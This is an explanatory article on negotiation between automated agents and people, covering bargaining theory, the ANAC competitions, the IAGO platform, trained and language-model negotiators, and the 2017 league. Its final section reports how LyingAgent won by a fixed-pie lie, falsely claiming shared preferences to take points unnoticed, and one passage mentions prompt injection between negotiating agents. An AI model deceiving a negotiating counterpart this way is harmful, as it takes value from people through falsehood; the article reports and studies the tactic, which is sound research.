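# Negotiation between AI agents and humans, and what the human-agent leagues show about people

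## What an agent and a person bargain over

In human-agent negotiation, a person bargains with an automated agent, a program that makes and answers offers without an operator choosing its moves. Most research on automated negotiation has studied agent-agent negotiation, in which every party is a program, but since 2017 researchers have also held competitions in which agents bargain with paid human participants. The early agents followed rules written by their designers, while many recent ones rely on language models.

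Researchers who study bargaining between people and machines want to know who gains, by what means, and whether the person notices. The terms of the deal show who gained, provided that someone has measured what those terms are worth to each side. The offers and messages show the means. Only the person can report what they noticed, usually by answering questions afterwards, and someone who never sees the other side's numbers can sincerely describe a lopsided deal as fair.

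### Issues and points

Most of the studies use one task, multi-issue bargaining. Two parties have to agree on several issues, such as the price of a car, its warranty, or how many of a certain item each party gets. Each party has a utility, the number of points an agreement is worth to it, and normally neither party sees the other's points. In *Negotiation as a Challenge Problem for Virtual Humans*, Gratch, DeVault and colleagues describe the task as the de facto standard for teaching and research in the social and computer sciences, because a few numbers are enough to create very different situations.

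*Results of the First Annual Human-Agent League of the Automated Negotiating Agents* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2018) describes the task the organisers set in 2017. It had four issues, with 3, 2, 6 and 3 items, and each side would have earned the same total by taking everything. Both sides gained most from the six-item issue, but they valued the two three-item issues differently. The table below follows that pattern with illustrative point values.

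| Issue | Items | Points per item, person | Points per item, agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Whoever took all 14 items would earn 49 points. The person can receive any number of each item, from none to all, so there are 4 × 3 × 7 × 4 = 336 possible deals.

Technical papers write the same thing on a scale from 0 to 1. Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation*, define the utility of an offer ω as

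U(ω) = w₁V₁(v₁) + w₂V₂(v₂) + … + wₘVₘ(vₘ)

where vⱼ is what the offer specifies for issue j, Vⱼ scores that outcome between 0 and 1, and the weights wⱼ, which add up to 1, give the importance of each issue. For the person in the example, issue A has a weight of 12/49. Two of the three A items score 2/3, so they contribute 8/49, or 8 points on the original scale. The formula assumes that the worth of one issue does not depend on what happens on another. The example makes the further simplification that every item of a kind is worth the same.

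Negotiators outside the laboratory aren't given such a table. In the 2017 league, the organisers assigned the points, and participants earned lottery tickets based on their scores, which gave them a reason to care. Gratch and colleagues point out that people also value fairness and keeping up a relationship, and a points table leaves both out. A participant who turns down a profitable deal because the agent was rude scores fewer points but may still have done what they wanted.

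### From an even split to a trade

Suppose the parties divide every issue as evenly as they can. The person takes two A items and one D item, the agent takes one A item and two D items, and they split B and C equally. The person earns 8 + 2 + 15 + 1 = 26 points and the agent also earns 26, so their joint points (the sum of both parties' points) are 52. This outcome is distributive because it divides value without raising the joint points.

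Both can do better if the person trades their one D item for the agent's one A item. Each item is worth 1 point to the party holding it and 4 to the other, so both gain 3 points and finish with 29. The person now has every A item and the agent every D item. The joint total rises to 58, and no deal can raise it further, because each of those items is with the party that values it more, and B and C items are worth the same to both.

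The swap is an example of logrolling, which means giving way on an issue one values less in return for an issue one values more. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on training language models to negotiate, gives a starker example in which two parties divide three books, a hat and two balls. The first party values each book and each ball at 2 points and the hat at nothing. The second values the hat at 6, each ball at 2 and the books at nothing. If the first takes the books and the second takes the hat, only the balls are left to divide, and with one ball each both parties have 8 of a possible 10 points.

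In the example, the trade yields 6 more joint points than the even split. This difference is the example's integrative potential, the room for raising joint points because the parties value the issues differently. The vocabulary comes from Richard Walton and Robert McKersie's 1965 study of labour relations, *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations*. As Walsh describes in *A classic negotiation framework, still applicable after 50 years*, the book distinguishes distributive bargaining, where one side's gain is the other's loss, from integrative bargaining, where both sides can gain.

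A deal can maximize joint points and still split them unevenly. For example, the parties could make the same trade of A for D, but with the agent taking four of the six C items.

| Deal | Person | Agent | Joint points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every issue split as evenly as possible | 26 | 26 | 52 |
| All of A for all of D, the rest halved | 29 | 29 | 58 |
| The same trade, but four C items to the agent | 24 | 34 | 58 |

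The person gets less than the plain even split would have given them, although the deal wastes nothing. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of negotiation tests for language models, distinguishes value creation, which enlarges the total, from value claiming, which shifts the shares. An agent can be good at both, and a person who sees only their own 24 points can't directly tell that the agent got 34.

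Neither side can see the 6 extra points at the outset. The person's column shows that A items are worth having and D items are not, but it doesn't show whether the reverse is true for the agent. If the agent had the same values as the person, all 336 deals would total 49 joint points, and there would be no extra points to find. People tend to assume that this is the case. *Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) found in two studies that most negotiators began by expecting the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Most of their learning about joint gains happened in the first few minutes, and those who learned early earned more than those who learned late. A substantial number failed to notice even fully compatible interests. Gratch and colleagues call the assumption that interests are completely opposed the fixed-pie bias.

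Sharing information can help the two sides find a better deal, but it carries a risk. If the person tells the agent that A matters more than D, the agent can propose the swap, but it can also work out how many C items the person will give up to get it. According to Gratch and colleagues, a party that reveals a lot and hears little in return invites exploitation, while two parties that keep quiet are likely to settle for about 26 each.

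### What each side gets without a deal

A deal is worth accepting only if it beats the best alternative to a negotiated agreement, or BATNA. *BATNAs in Negotiation* (Sebenius, 2016) traces the acronym to *Getting to Yes* by Roger Fisher, William Ury and Bruce Patton. The alternative may be a deal with somebody else, a lawsuit, a strike or going without. Sebenius objects to the common complaint of having "no BATNA", because something always follows a refusal, however bad. The league organisers simplify the matter by stating the BATNA as a number of points.

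The zone of possible agreement is the set of deals that both parties prefer to their BATNAs. If each BATNA in the example is worth 10 points, the zone contains many deals. If each is worth 28, the even split is unacceptable to both parties, and only the 29–29 trade, out of 336 possible deals, remains in the zone. If the parties don't find that trade, they won't reach an agreement, so integrative potential can determine whether there is a deal at all.

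BATNAs also affect what counts as an equal outcome. Zhu and colleagues define each party's surplus as its points minus its BATNA, and measure each party's share of the total surplus. Suppose the person could get 10 points elsewhere and the agent 20. The 29–29 trade then gives the person a surplus of 19 and the agent 9, so the person gets 68 per cent of the total surplus even though the points are equal. The 2017 league ranked agents by points and *PieArena* ranks models by share of surplus, so their results can't be compared directly.

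Even trained people fail to capture all of the available surplus. Zhu and colleagues had 23 pairs of business students negotiate a job offer at the end of a negotiation course, and the pairs reached an average of 87 per cent of the largest possible total surplus.

Keskin and colleagues use another measure, the distance from the Nash bargaining solution, the deal with the highest product of the two utilities (they set both parties' no-deal value at zero). In the example, that deal is the 29–29 trade. On the scale from 0 to 1, the even split is about 0.09 away from it and the 24–34 deal about 0.14. The wasteful but equal deal therefore ranks above the efficient but unequal one on this measure, though it ranks below it on joint points.

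### Taking turns

Much of the research uses the alternating-offers protocol. *Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues, 2017) describes the two-party version. One party makes an offer, and the other accepts it, makes a counter-offer or walks away. They take turns until someone accepts, someone leaves or time runs out. Without a deal, each side falls back on its best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA).

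Because the parties take turns, researchers can describe behaviour simply by comparing each offer with the same party's previous one. In the scheme Keskin and colleagues use, a concession lowers one's own points and raises the other party's, a selfish move does the reverse, and a fortunate move raises both. Offering the agent one more C item is a concession of 5 points. Going from the even split to the trade of A for D is a fortunate move.

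Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, worked out how two perfectly rational players would divide a pie of size 1 under such rules if both lose by delay. Suppose that with each round the pie keeps a fraction d₁ of its value to the first player and d₂ of its value to the second. The only division consistent with perfect reasoning on both sides then gives the first player, who makes the opening offer, (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂) of the pie. With both fractions at 0.9, that is about 53 per cent. If each player instead loses a fixed amount per round, and the first player loses less than the second, the first player gets the whole pie.

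In *The Sixth Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC 2015)*, Fujita, Aydoğan and colleagues (2017) give two reasons for not applying standard game theory directly to negotiation. The theory assumes complete information, which agents seldom have, and perfect rationality, whereas people make mistakes and respond to social and cultural pressures. Designers therefore use heuristics, which are rules of thumb for what to offer and when to accept. No proof establishes that a heuristic is good, so someone has to test it.

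### The competition

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) gave researchers common scenarios and software for testing their agents. According to Fujita and colleagues, researchers had been using their own set-ups and could hardly compare results. Seven teams entered in 2010 and 24 in 2015, and the organisers kept making the problem harder. In 2011 they made the value of a deal shrink over time, in 2012 they gave agents a reservation value (the points they would get without a deal), and in 2015 they had each agent face two opponents at once.

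All of those opponents were programs. The organisers added a human-agent league in 2017 because, according to Mell and colleagues, bargaining with people is a fundamentally different problem. *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2020) adds a practical reason, which is that as chatbots and similar agents spread, designers need to know how to make them work in social settings. The human leagues of 2017 to 2022 ran on a web platform called IAGO, which did not enforce turns and let either side make offers that covered only some of the issues.

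The current series, the Human-Agent Negotiation League (HAN), has returned to alternating offers and lets both sides attach text to them, according to ANAC's *Call for Submissions* (2026). The organisers rank agents by the utility they achieve against a variety of people, and also evaluate how those people perceived the agents. ANAC (2026) has also announced a league for 2027 in which an agent and a person negotiate as a team against a third party.

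### Why researchers build such agents

Researchers give three reasons for the effort, and each implies a different idea of a successful agent. One is to train people. Gratch and colleagues consider most people poor negotiators and criticise the usual classroom remedy, in which students do bargaining exercises with each other. A semester has room for only a few exercises, and many beginners paired with other beginners never discover what the exercise is meant to teach. An agent can practise with a student as often as the student likes, behave as the lesson requires and keep a record for feedback. It succeeds if the student bargains well later, regardless of its own score.

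Agents may also represent people. Mell and colleagues give the example of Google Duplex, a system Google demonstrated in 2018 that telephones a business to arrange an appointment for its user. In this role, the agent negotiates with someone other than its user. Points it takes from that person are a gain for its user, so the person may object to the same skill that makes the agent a good representative.

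The remaining reason is that agents give researchers more control over experiments. Psychologists who study negotiation often use a confederate, an assistant who plays a scripted part opposite the real participant, but human confederates tire and drift from the script. Mell and colleagues point out that an agent stays the same throughout a study. Researchers can have it show anger to only half of the participants, keep its offers identical, and attribute a difference in the results to the anger. They lose some of that control with a language model that words each reply afresh, unless they fix its offers separately from its talk.

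## How an agent built for people differs from one built for other agents

The agents in the early ANAC tournaments used many different strategies but were mostly built from the same parts. In *Decoupling Negotiating Agents to Explore the Space of Negotiation Strategies*, Baarslag, Hindriks and colleagues took apart 21 agents from the 2010 to 2012 competitions. They found that most consist of a bidding strategy, which sets how much to ask for, an opponent model, which estimates what a deal is worth to the other side, and an acceptance condition, which determines whether to take the current offer. All the agents use an additive utility function like the one in the previous section, which lets them score any deal instantly.

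When an offer arrives, the agent records it and updates its opponent model. The bidding strategy then lists counter-offers that are worth about the same to the agent, and the agent picks the one that seems best for the other side. The acceptance condition runs last. The agent may therefore prepare a counter-offer that it never sends, but this order lets it follow a sensible rule of accepting any offer at least as good as what it was about to request.

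### A target that falls with time

Many bidding strategies set a target that depends only on the clock. The idea goes back to Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents*, who developed it for programs that buy and sell services. Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating practical negotiating agents*, give the target at time t as

target(t) = Pmin + (Pmax − Pmin) × (1 − F(t)), where F(t) = k + (1 − k) × t^(1/e)

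Time runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline. Pmax and Pmin are the most and the least the agent will ask for, k is the share of that range it gives up at the start, and e controls the shape of the curve. A small e makes the agent stubborn, which is traditionally called Boulware, and a large e makes it yielding, which is called Conceder.

With k = 0 and e = 0.2, F at half time is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, so the agent still asks for 97 per cent of its range. With e = 2, F is the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71, so the agent asks for 29 per cent. The table applies this to the earlier four-issue example, where the agent starts at 49 points and ends at a BATNA of 10.

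| Time elapsed | Boulware (e = 0.2) | Linear (e = 1) | Conceder (e = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 49.0 | 39.3 | 29.5 |
| One half | 47.8 | 29.5 | 21.4 |
| Nine tenths | 26.0 | 13.9 | 12.0 |
| Deadline | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

At half time the Boulware agent's closest offer is worth 48 points to itself. It keeps everything except one A item, which leaves the person with 4 points. The Conceder's closest offer is worth 21 points to itself. Many deals give the agent 21 points, so the opponent model matters in choosing among them. In one, the agent keeps every D item, both B items and one C item, and the person gets 37 points. In another, the agent keeps every A item, both B items, two C items and one D item, and the person gets 22. The person is far more likely to accept the first deal.

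Many agents tell such deals apart by counting how often each value appears in the opponent's bids, as HardHeaded, the winner of the 2011 tournament, did. If the other side asks for all the A items in every bid but keeps changing its demands on D, A probably matters more to it. BRAMAgent, another finalist, kept the same count for the ten most recent offers, and proposed its own favourite deal ten times while it gathered the data. The minimum it would accept fell in steps. In a three-minute negotiation, it required 93 per cent of its maximum utility for the first minute, 85 per cent until 150 seconds, 70 per cent until 175 seconds, and 20 per cent in the last five seconds.

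An agent whose target depends only on time can be exploited by an opponent that refuses to concede. Baarslag and colleagues ran the 2011 finalists and some simple benchmark agents against a Hardliner, which always repeats its favourite deal. They scored concessions from 0, for none, to 1, for offering the opponent its best deal. Boulware and Conceder both reached 1, because an agent that follows a time-based curve eventually reaches the bottom of it. HardHeaded conceded 0.62 to the Hardliner but only 0.04 to an opponent that conceded steadily, so it did well against the softer agents in the tournament.

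### What changes when the opponent is a person

Models that rely on counting need many offers to learn from. According to *Conflict-based negotiation strategy for human-agent negotiation*, models developed for agent-agent negotiation may predict well after hundreds of offers. Two programs can exchange thousands in a few minutes, but a session with a person rarely goes beyond 20 or 30. BRAMAgent's ten identical opening bids would use up at least a third of such a session.

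A Boulware agent plans to make most of its concessions near the deadline, but a person who has been offered 4 points out of 49 for half the session may be too angry or tired to wait for them. An agent that follows its equilibrium strategy, the best reply to a perfectly rational opponent, can also fail with people. *Automated Negotiations*, Lin and Kraus's review of agents tested on people, describes experiments in which such an agent kept proposing the same offer, people became frustrated, and the negotiation often ended without a deal. Lin and Kraus add that people's wish to return favours and their sense of fairness make their choices hard to predict.

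People negotiate by talking about their preferences as well as by making offers. Designers of agent-agent systems usually ignore statements about preferences because they take no effort to make and may be false. *The Impact of Implicit Information Exchange in Human-agent Negotiations* (Johnson and Gratch, 2020) contrasts this with inexperienced human negotiators, who pay attention to a remark such as "I want apples more than bananas" but tend to overlook the same information in a series of offers. If an agent reveals its priorities only through its bids, an inexperienced human opponent is therefore likely to miss them.

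An agent that listens to people has to cope with their lies, hedges and mistakes. It also has to interpret an angry face and decide how to respond. Its designers have to consider timing too, because a person can't read dozens of offers a second and may take a silence as a refusal or as a chance to think.

### IAGO and Pinocchio

Johnathan Mell and Jonathan Gratch built the IAGO platform to let agents bargain in a more human way. In *IAGO*, they observe that people seldom make complete offers until late in a negotiation and rarely treat earlier, partial ones as binding. The platform therefore allows partial offers and doesn't enforce turns.

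The person works in a web browser and chooses messages from a menu. Some are set phrases, such as "Why don't you make an offer?" Others state or ask about preferences between issues, using one of five relations (more than, less than, equal to, best and least), which makes ten types. The person can also send emojis, and the agent can answer with an emoji and a change of expression on its portrait. IAGO does not detect the person's feelings, and the agent's expression does not have to match its calculations. A flashing ellipsis shows that the agent is preparing an offer. Either side can go back on an informal agreement without penalty, and only formal acceptance of a complete deal ends the game.

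With menus, the agent doesn't have to understand free text, but people can only say what the designer has listed. They can rank issues but can't say how much more one is worth than another.

Pinocchio, the agent supplied with the platform, is one of four that Mell and Gratch built for an experiment on tone and openness, described in *Grumpy & Pinocchio*. It never lies. It answers direct questions about its preferences, smiles at good offers and looks sad at bad ones. It makes an offer when the person asks for one or after it rejects one of the person's offers. Its offers build up a deal piece by piece, giving the person one item of the kind they seem to want most and the agent one of the kind it wants most. If both seem to want the same kind most, the agent tries to split those items between them.

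Pinocchio's acceptance rule replaces the falling target with a test of fairness. An offer must bring the agent some gain, and the person's gain can exceed the agent's only by less than the number of issues. With four issues, a partial offer that gave the agent 7 points and the person 10 would pass. The agent then applies the same test to everything agreed so far, because three such offers in a row would put the person 9 points ahead. However, the agent has to estimate the person's points, so a lopsided deal can pass both tests if the estimate is wrong.

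### Working out preferences from statements

Pinocchio's estimate comes from a process of elimination. It starts with every possible order of importance and crosses out those that contradict what the person has said. Four issues can be ordered in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. If the person in the example says that they like A more than B, half of these go, which leaves 12. If they then say that C is best, C must come first and A must still come before B, so three orders remain:

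- C, A, B, D
- C, A, D, B
- C, D, A, B

The first is correct. Two honest remarks were enough to identify it, whereas a counting model might need many offers. The remarks do not show how many points separate A from B.

The agent has to act before it has narrowed the list of possible orders to one. In the 2017 description by Mell and Gratch, it picks the remaining order that is best for itself, one in which the person cares least about what the agent wants most. The agent in the example values C most and D next, so it picks C, A, B, D, which puts D last. This happens to be right, and the agent can propose trading A for D straight away. Johnson and Gratch instead describe Pinocchio as assuming that the person shares its priorities until told otherwise. Under that rule it would pick C, D, A, B, the order closest to its own, and try to split the D items. With the same two statements to go on,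 it would make a worse first proposal, and the person would have to say more before the agent found the trade.

Suppose the person later says that they prefer B to A. No order fits all three statements, so Pinocchio checks whether removing the oldest one would resolve the conflict. It would, so the agent drops "A over B" and tells the person. When removing the oldest statement doesn't resolve a conflict, the agent tries the next oldest. If only removing the newest works, it discards the whole history and starts again.

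This procedure catches contradictions, so it misses a lie that the person tells consistently. If someone falsely says that D is their favourite, six possible orders fit the claim. All six are wrong, but Pinocchio has no evidence against them. The person can then "give up" D items they hardly want and ask for something valuable in return. The agent also truthfully answers questions about what it wants, which gives the person the information they need to plan this.

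### Agents that met people before the leagues

Sarit Kraus and her colleagues tested agents on people long before IAGO. The oldest agent in the review by Lin and Kraus is Diplomat, which Kraus and Daniel Lehmann built in the 1980s to play the board game Diplomacy. It estimated whether other players would keep their promises and sometimes broke its own. Most human players couldn't tell which player was the program, but games took so long that the researchers couldn't run enough for a statistical test.

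A later agent, by Ron Katz and Kraus, played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can only accept or refuse. The agent offered the next person more after a refusal and less after an acceptance. It earned more than the average human proposer. However, its method needs a long series of one-off encounters and is little help when the same person comes back with a counter-offer.

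The QOAgent, by Raz Lin, Kraus and colleagues, handled several issues and a richer exchange that included questions and promises. It worked from a short list of opponent types, such as a negotiator who thinks long-term and one who doesn't, each with its own utility function. After every move it revised the probability of each type. Suppose two types are equally likely at first, and the person makes an offer that the first type would make 60 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent. The probability of the first type then rises from 50 to 75 per cent. The agent chose its offers with a cautious maximin-type rule, which judges options by their worst case, instead of maximizing expected utility as the textbook approach would.

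According to the review, the QOAgent reached more agreements and earned more points than people did in the same role, and joint points were also higher when it took part. But an earlier report on the project, *An Automated Agent for Bilateral Negotiations with Bounded Rational Agents* (Wilkenfeld, Barry and colleagues, 2006), found that the agent did significantly better than people on only one side of the negotiation, with no significant difference on the other. Lin and Kraus acknowledge that the agent could not represent a person who fitted none of its types, and that it slowed down when there were many possible offers.

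KBAgent replaced the list of types with records of real people. *Facing the challenge of human-agent negotiations via effective general opponent modeling* reports that the agent met each person only once but used a database of past sessions with others. This lets it start with a good idea of how people in general behave, which helps because it cannot learn much about a stranger in 20 offers.

The next step was to let people type freely instead of using menus. When a language module was added to a leading existing agent, the agent obtained significantly worse agreements for itself, while people did as well as before. *First steps in chat-based negotiating agents* attributes this to the agent's strategy, because people in conversation make offers that leave some issues open, and agents built to exchange complete deals had no good way to handle them. *NegoChat* (Rosenfeld, Zuckerman and colleagues,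 2014) presented an agent of the same name that combined language processing with a strategy suited to such conversations.

Lin and Kraus found no single feature that explained why the agents in their review negotiated well with people. Several agents made some of their choices at random, which makes an agent harder to manipulate, and several used a database of earlier sessions. None followed an equilibrium strategy.

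### Listening to offers as well as words

Pinocchio ignores what a person's offers reveal. Johnson and Gratch tested whether changing this would help, and whether people would benefit if the agent's own offers revealed more. Participants played job candidates who had seven minutes to agree on salary, bonus, stock options and vacation with an agent playing an HR manager. Salary was worth the most to both sides, but both could gain if the candidate took a bigger bonus in exchange for fewer days off.

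The improved opponent model averaged two sets of issue weights. It calculated the first from the person's statements, as the number of favourable mentions of an issue minus the number of unfavourable ones. It calculated the second from offers, as the ratio of what the person claimed on an issue to what they left for the agent. Unlike elimination, this method doesn't fail when someone contradicts themselves, because one contradictory remark only shifts the count.

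The researchers varied the agent's offers separately. Many deals are equally good for the agent, but some reveal more about its priorities than others. Half of the participants met an agent that spread its demands as evenly as possible across the issues. The other half met one that claimed the most on the issues it valued most and gave way on the rest, so it was also proposing trades.

Of 280 people recruited, 232 passed the attention checks. The agent ranked people's priorities more accurately when it used their offers as well as their statements, but overall this did not raise joint points. Revealing offers raised average joint points from 102.3 to 106.2 and the participants' own points from 36.3 to 40.8. So the offers the agent made mattered more than its better understanding of the person.

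Johnson and Gratch also conclude that the revealing offers made participants worse at naming the agent's priorities. This evidence is shaky, because the paper reports a test statistic of 1.458 with a p-value of 0.002, and a statistic that small would not be significant. The results on satisfaction are clearer. Among people whose agent used the simpler opponent model, those who received revealing offers earned more than the others but were less satisfied with the outcome, rating it 4.98 out of 7 compared with 5.65. Johnson and Gratch suggest that an agent should explain its reasoning, for example by remarking that the person seems willing to give up vacation days.

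### Agents that learn by practising

All of these agents follow strategies that someone wrote. An alternative is to train a neural network on human conversations and then have it improve by negotiating with a copy of itself. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can go wrong. Its agents, small networks by the standards of today's language models, divided books, hats and balls through typed conversation. About 80 per cent of the human conversations in the training data ended in a deal, so a network that imitated them learned to agree to almost anything. In one example it accepted a division worth nothing to it. Practising against such a partner gives an agent no incentive to learn to compromise.

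To fix this, the researchers varied the agent's reward and its practice partner. A selfish agent was rewarded only for its own points. A fair agent's reward was its own points minus 0.75 times the gap between the two sides' scores, a formula adapted from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. An 8–8 split is worth 8 to the fair agent, and a 10–6 split in its favour is worth 7. The practice partner could be the agreeable imitator, a fair agent or a selfish one. Any practice conversation that reached 20 messages counted as a failure, with no points for either side.

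Each of the six resulting agents then negotiated with about 100 people. In the averages below, a failure to agree counts as zero, and the most either side could earn was 10.

| Reward | Practice partner | Person's points | Agent's points | No deal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Imitator | 5.72 | 5.99 | 5.15 |
| Fair | Fair | 5.87 | 6.04 | 6.00 |
| Fair | Selfish | 5.59 | 5.80 | 5.15 |
| Selfish | Imitator | 4.70 | 5.58 | 19.79 |
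| Selfish | Fair | 4.59 | 5.20 | 24.44 |
| Selfish | Selfish | 6.18 | 5.90 | 9.71 |

Selfish agents trained with soft partners failed to reach a deal with a fifth to a quarter of the people they negotiated with. The selfish agent trained with a selfish partner had learned that stubbornness can lose a deal, and it failed about half as often. People also earned more against it than against the other selfish agents. The agents' own scores did not differ significantly, so the study doesn't show that training with a selfish partner raises an agent's score. Selfish agents earned more than fair ones when they reached a deal, 6.79 points against 6.28, but their failed negotiations cancelled out that advantage. People liked the fair agents better and were more satisfied with the results.

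### What a language model replaces

A large language model can negotiate with no training for the task. The designer writes a prompt that gives the model its role, the issues, the value of each outcome and perhaps some advice on tactics. At each turn the model receives the conversation so far and writes a reply. In many set-ups it first writes out reasoning that the other side doesn't see, then adds its offer in a fixed format that software can read. MIT Sloan describes a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between such agents, in which entrants only had to design a prompt.

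| Part | Rule-based agent | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Utility function | Code computes the exact value of any deal | The prompt lists values or priorities, and the model has to work out what a deal is worth |
| Target | A formula or a fairness rule | Instructions in the prompt, if any, and the model's own tendencies |
| Opponent model | Counts, eliminated orders or probabilities | Inferences the model draws from the conversation |
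| Acceptance | A threshold or comparison | The model's decision at that turn |
| Messages | Phrases from a menu | Free text |

Using a language model removes several of the old obstacles. The model can follow a half-finished offer, a hedge or a complaint, and the designer doesn't have to write a phrase for every occasion. But the designer gives up guarantees. A rule-based agent with a minimum of 10 points never accepts 9, while a model may do so unless separate software checks its decisions. The other side can also attack the model through the messages it sends. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) discusses prompt injection as a tactic in bargaining between AI agents, where one agent sends text that the other treats as an instruction. A person can try this too.

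*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that knows what the other side wants can use that knowledge to its advantage. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. In some negotiations, the researchers gave the buyer, the seller or both a ranked list of the other side's priorities. They ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement and scored results from 0, the walk-away point, to 1, the ideal deal.

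Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The buyer's average rose from 0.650 to 0.719, while the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, but the seller's loss is less than twice its standard error and could be chance. Still, there is no sign that the information helped the seller. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13 to 22 per cent.

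The models had taken in the information: when the researchers used another language model to extract beliefs about the opponent from the written reasoning, informed buyers' beliefs were more than 70 per cent accurate by the middle of the negotiation. But when a model moved towards what it had identified as the other side's wishes, it usually gained little or nothing on its own priorities in the same offer. In terms of the earlier example, it would correctly note that the person wants A items and hand them over without asking for D items in return. Sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price for it. Final prices were much more closely related to the first price anyone mentioned than to how much either side cared about price.

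Cosentino and colleagues then required the models to name something to give and something to ask for before each offer. Among informed pairs, this raised the share of failed negotiations from 13 to 20 per cent and did not bring the deals closer to the efficient ones. The two sides' proposals often didn't fit together, even though each looked sensible by itself.

The researchers repeated the experiments with another model, DeepSeek-R1. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. No people took part, so the study can't show how much a person would gain from such an agent's generosity. The study's main finding fits the older evidence. Johnson and Gratch's agent also became better at reading its opponent without getting better deals, and Baarslag, Hindriks and colleagues had warned that an agent with an excellent opponent model can still do badly if it concedes too fast.

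The older design limits this risk by first setting how many points the agent will keep, and only then using the opponent model to choose among deals that meet that target. What the agent learns about the other side can change which concessions it makes, but not how many points it gives up. A language model that writes its next offer directly does not separate these steps unless the designer builds that in. Cosentino and colleagues suggest having agents search through possible sequences of offers, and training models on the results of whole negotiations instead of the quality of single replies.

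## The 2017 league, in which a lying agent scored highest

The first human-agent league tested five submitted agents on people, with Pinocchio, the fair-minded agent supplied with the IAGO platform, as a baseline. Mell and colleagues, who organised the league, recruited 25 adults living in the United States for each agent through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant negotiated once, for 10 minutes, with one agent over four issues. The organisers paid everyone regardless of the result, but a better score earned more tickets in a lottery for several $10 credits. They excluded ten people whose agent crashed and did not replace them.

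The designers had Pinocchio's source code and the menu of messages that participants had to use, though their own agents could send any message. The designers didn't know the task, only that each side would earn the same total by taking every item.

The organisers awarded separate prizes for points and for likeability. The likeability score came from three questions, answered on a seven-point scale, about how satisfied participants were with the agreement, how much they liked their opponent and whether they would negotiate with it again.

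### The entrants

All six agents were scripted. Their designers had written the rules by which they made offers, showed emotions and, in one case, lied.

Two agents came from Southwest University in China and resembled the time-based agents of the older tournaments. Cena opened by asking for 90 per cent of the total value, which would be about 44 of the 49 points in the four-issue example. It conceded slowly until the last three minutes, then sped up. It backed its demands with tough statements and negative emotions, but tried to give the person their most valuable item first. Wotan also started high, but it conceded further and faster, especially when it expected a concession to raise the joint points. It made only complete offers, to save time. The organisers describe its text and emotions as neutral in one place, but in another they say it built rapport through positive emotion.

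Elphaba, from the College of Management Academic Studies in Israel, scored how reliable the person seemed. The score rose when the agent detected a preference and fell when the person contradicted an earlier statement, and the agent showed anger, happiness or sadness accordingly. Murphy, from Özyeğin University in Turkey, stored people's stated preferences in a graph, made pessimistic assumptions about what they wanted and occasionally told jokes.

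LyingAgent was friendly and misled people into believing it wanted the same items they did. Its author, Zahra Nazari, worked at the University of Southern California, as did two of the organisers, Johnathan Mell and Jonathan Gratch. Nazari and Gratch had already published an analysis of the tactic, so this entry tested an idea from the organisers' own institute.

### Points and liking

LyingAgent earned an average of 9.64 points more than the baseline agent, Pinocchio, and Cena earned 6.86 more. Both differences were statistically significant. The organisers gave LyingAgent first prize because its average was higher than Cena's, although the 2.78-point difference between them was not statistically significant.

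Cena made extreme demands and hostile remarks but still outscored a fair agent, which is surprising given the warnings about stubborn agents. Each participant met an agent only once, so any ill will Cena caused could not hurt its results in later negotiations.

The more messages Cena sent, the less people liked it, whereas Wotan's messages went with higher ratings. Wotan won the likeability prize and Elphaba came second, with no significant difference between them. Pinocchio, the sample code, had a higher average rating than either, by 1.18 points over Wotan and 1.47 over Elphaba on the seven-point scale, though its lead over Wotan fell just short of significance (p = 0.068).

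People also liked Cena and Wotan less when those agents took a larger share of the points. The same tendency appeared for every other agent except LyingAgent, whose ratings rose slightly, but not significantly, with its share. Opinions of LyingAgent varied widely, and the organisers think people rated it well when they believed the lie.

### How the fixed-pie lie works

LyingAgent used a tactic called a fixed-pie lie, pretending to want the same things as the other party so that giving up items it barely valued looked like a concession. In the four-issue example, the person values A items at 4 points each and D items at 1, while the agent's real values are the reverse. The agent claims to share the person's values, gives up every A item, and in return takes all of D, four of the six C items and one of the two B items.

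| Issue | Who gets what | Person's points | Agent's points by its pretended values | Agent's real points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All 3 to the person | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 each | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 to the person, 4 to the agent | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| D | All 3 to the agent | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| Total | | 24 | 25 | 34 |

The person gets 24 points and the agent gets 34, but to the person it looks like a split of 24 to 25. Two honest parties who traded A for D and halved the rest would have had 29 each, so the lie moves 5 points from the person to the agent. The person can learn little about the lie from their own score, because 24 is about half of the 49 points they could earn by taking everything.

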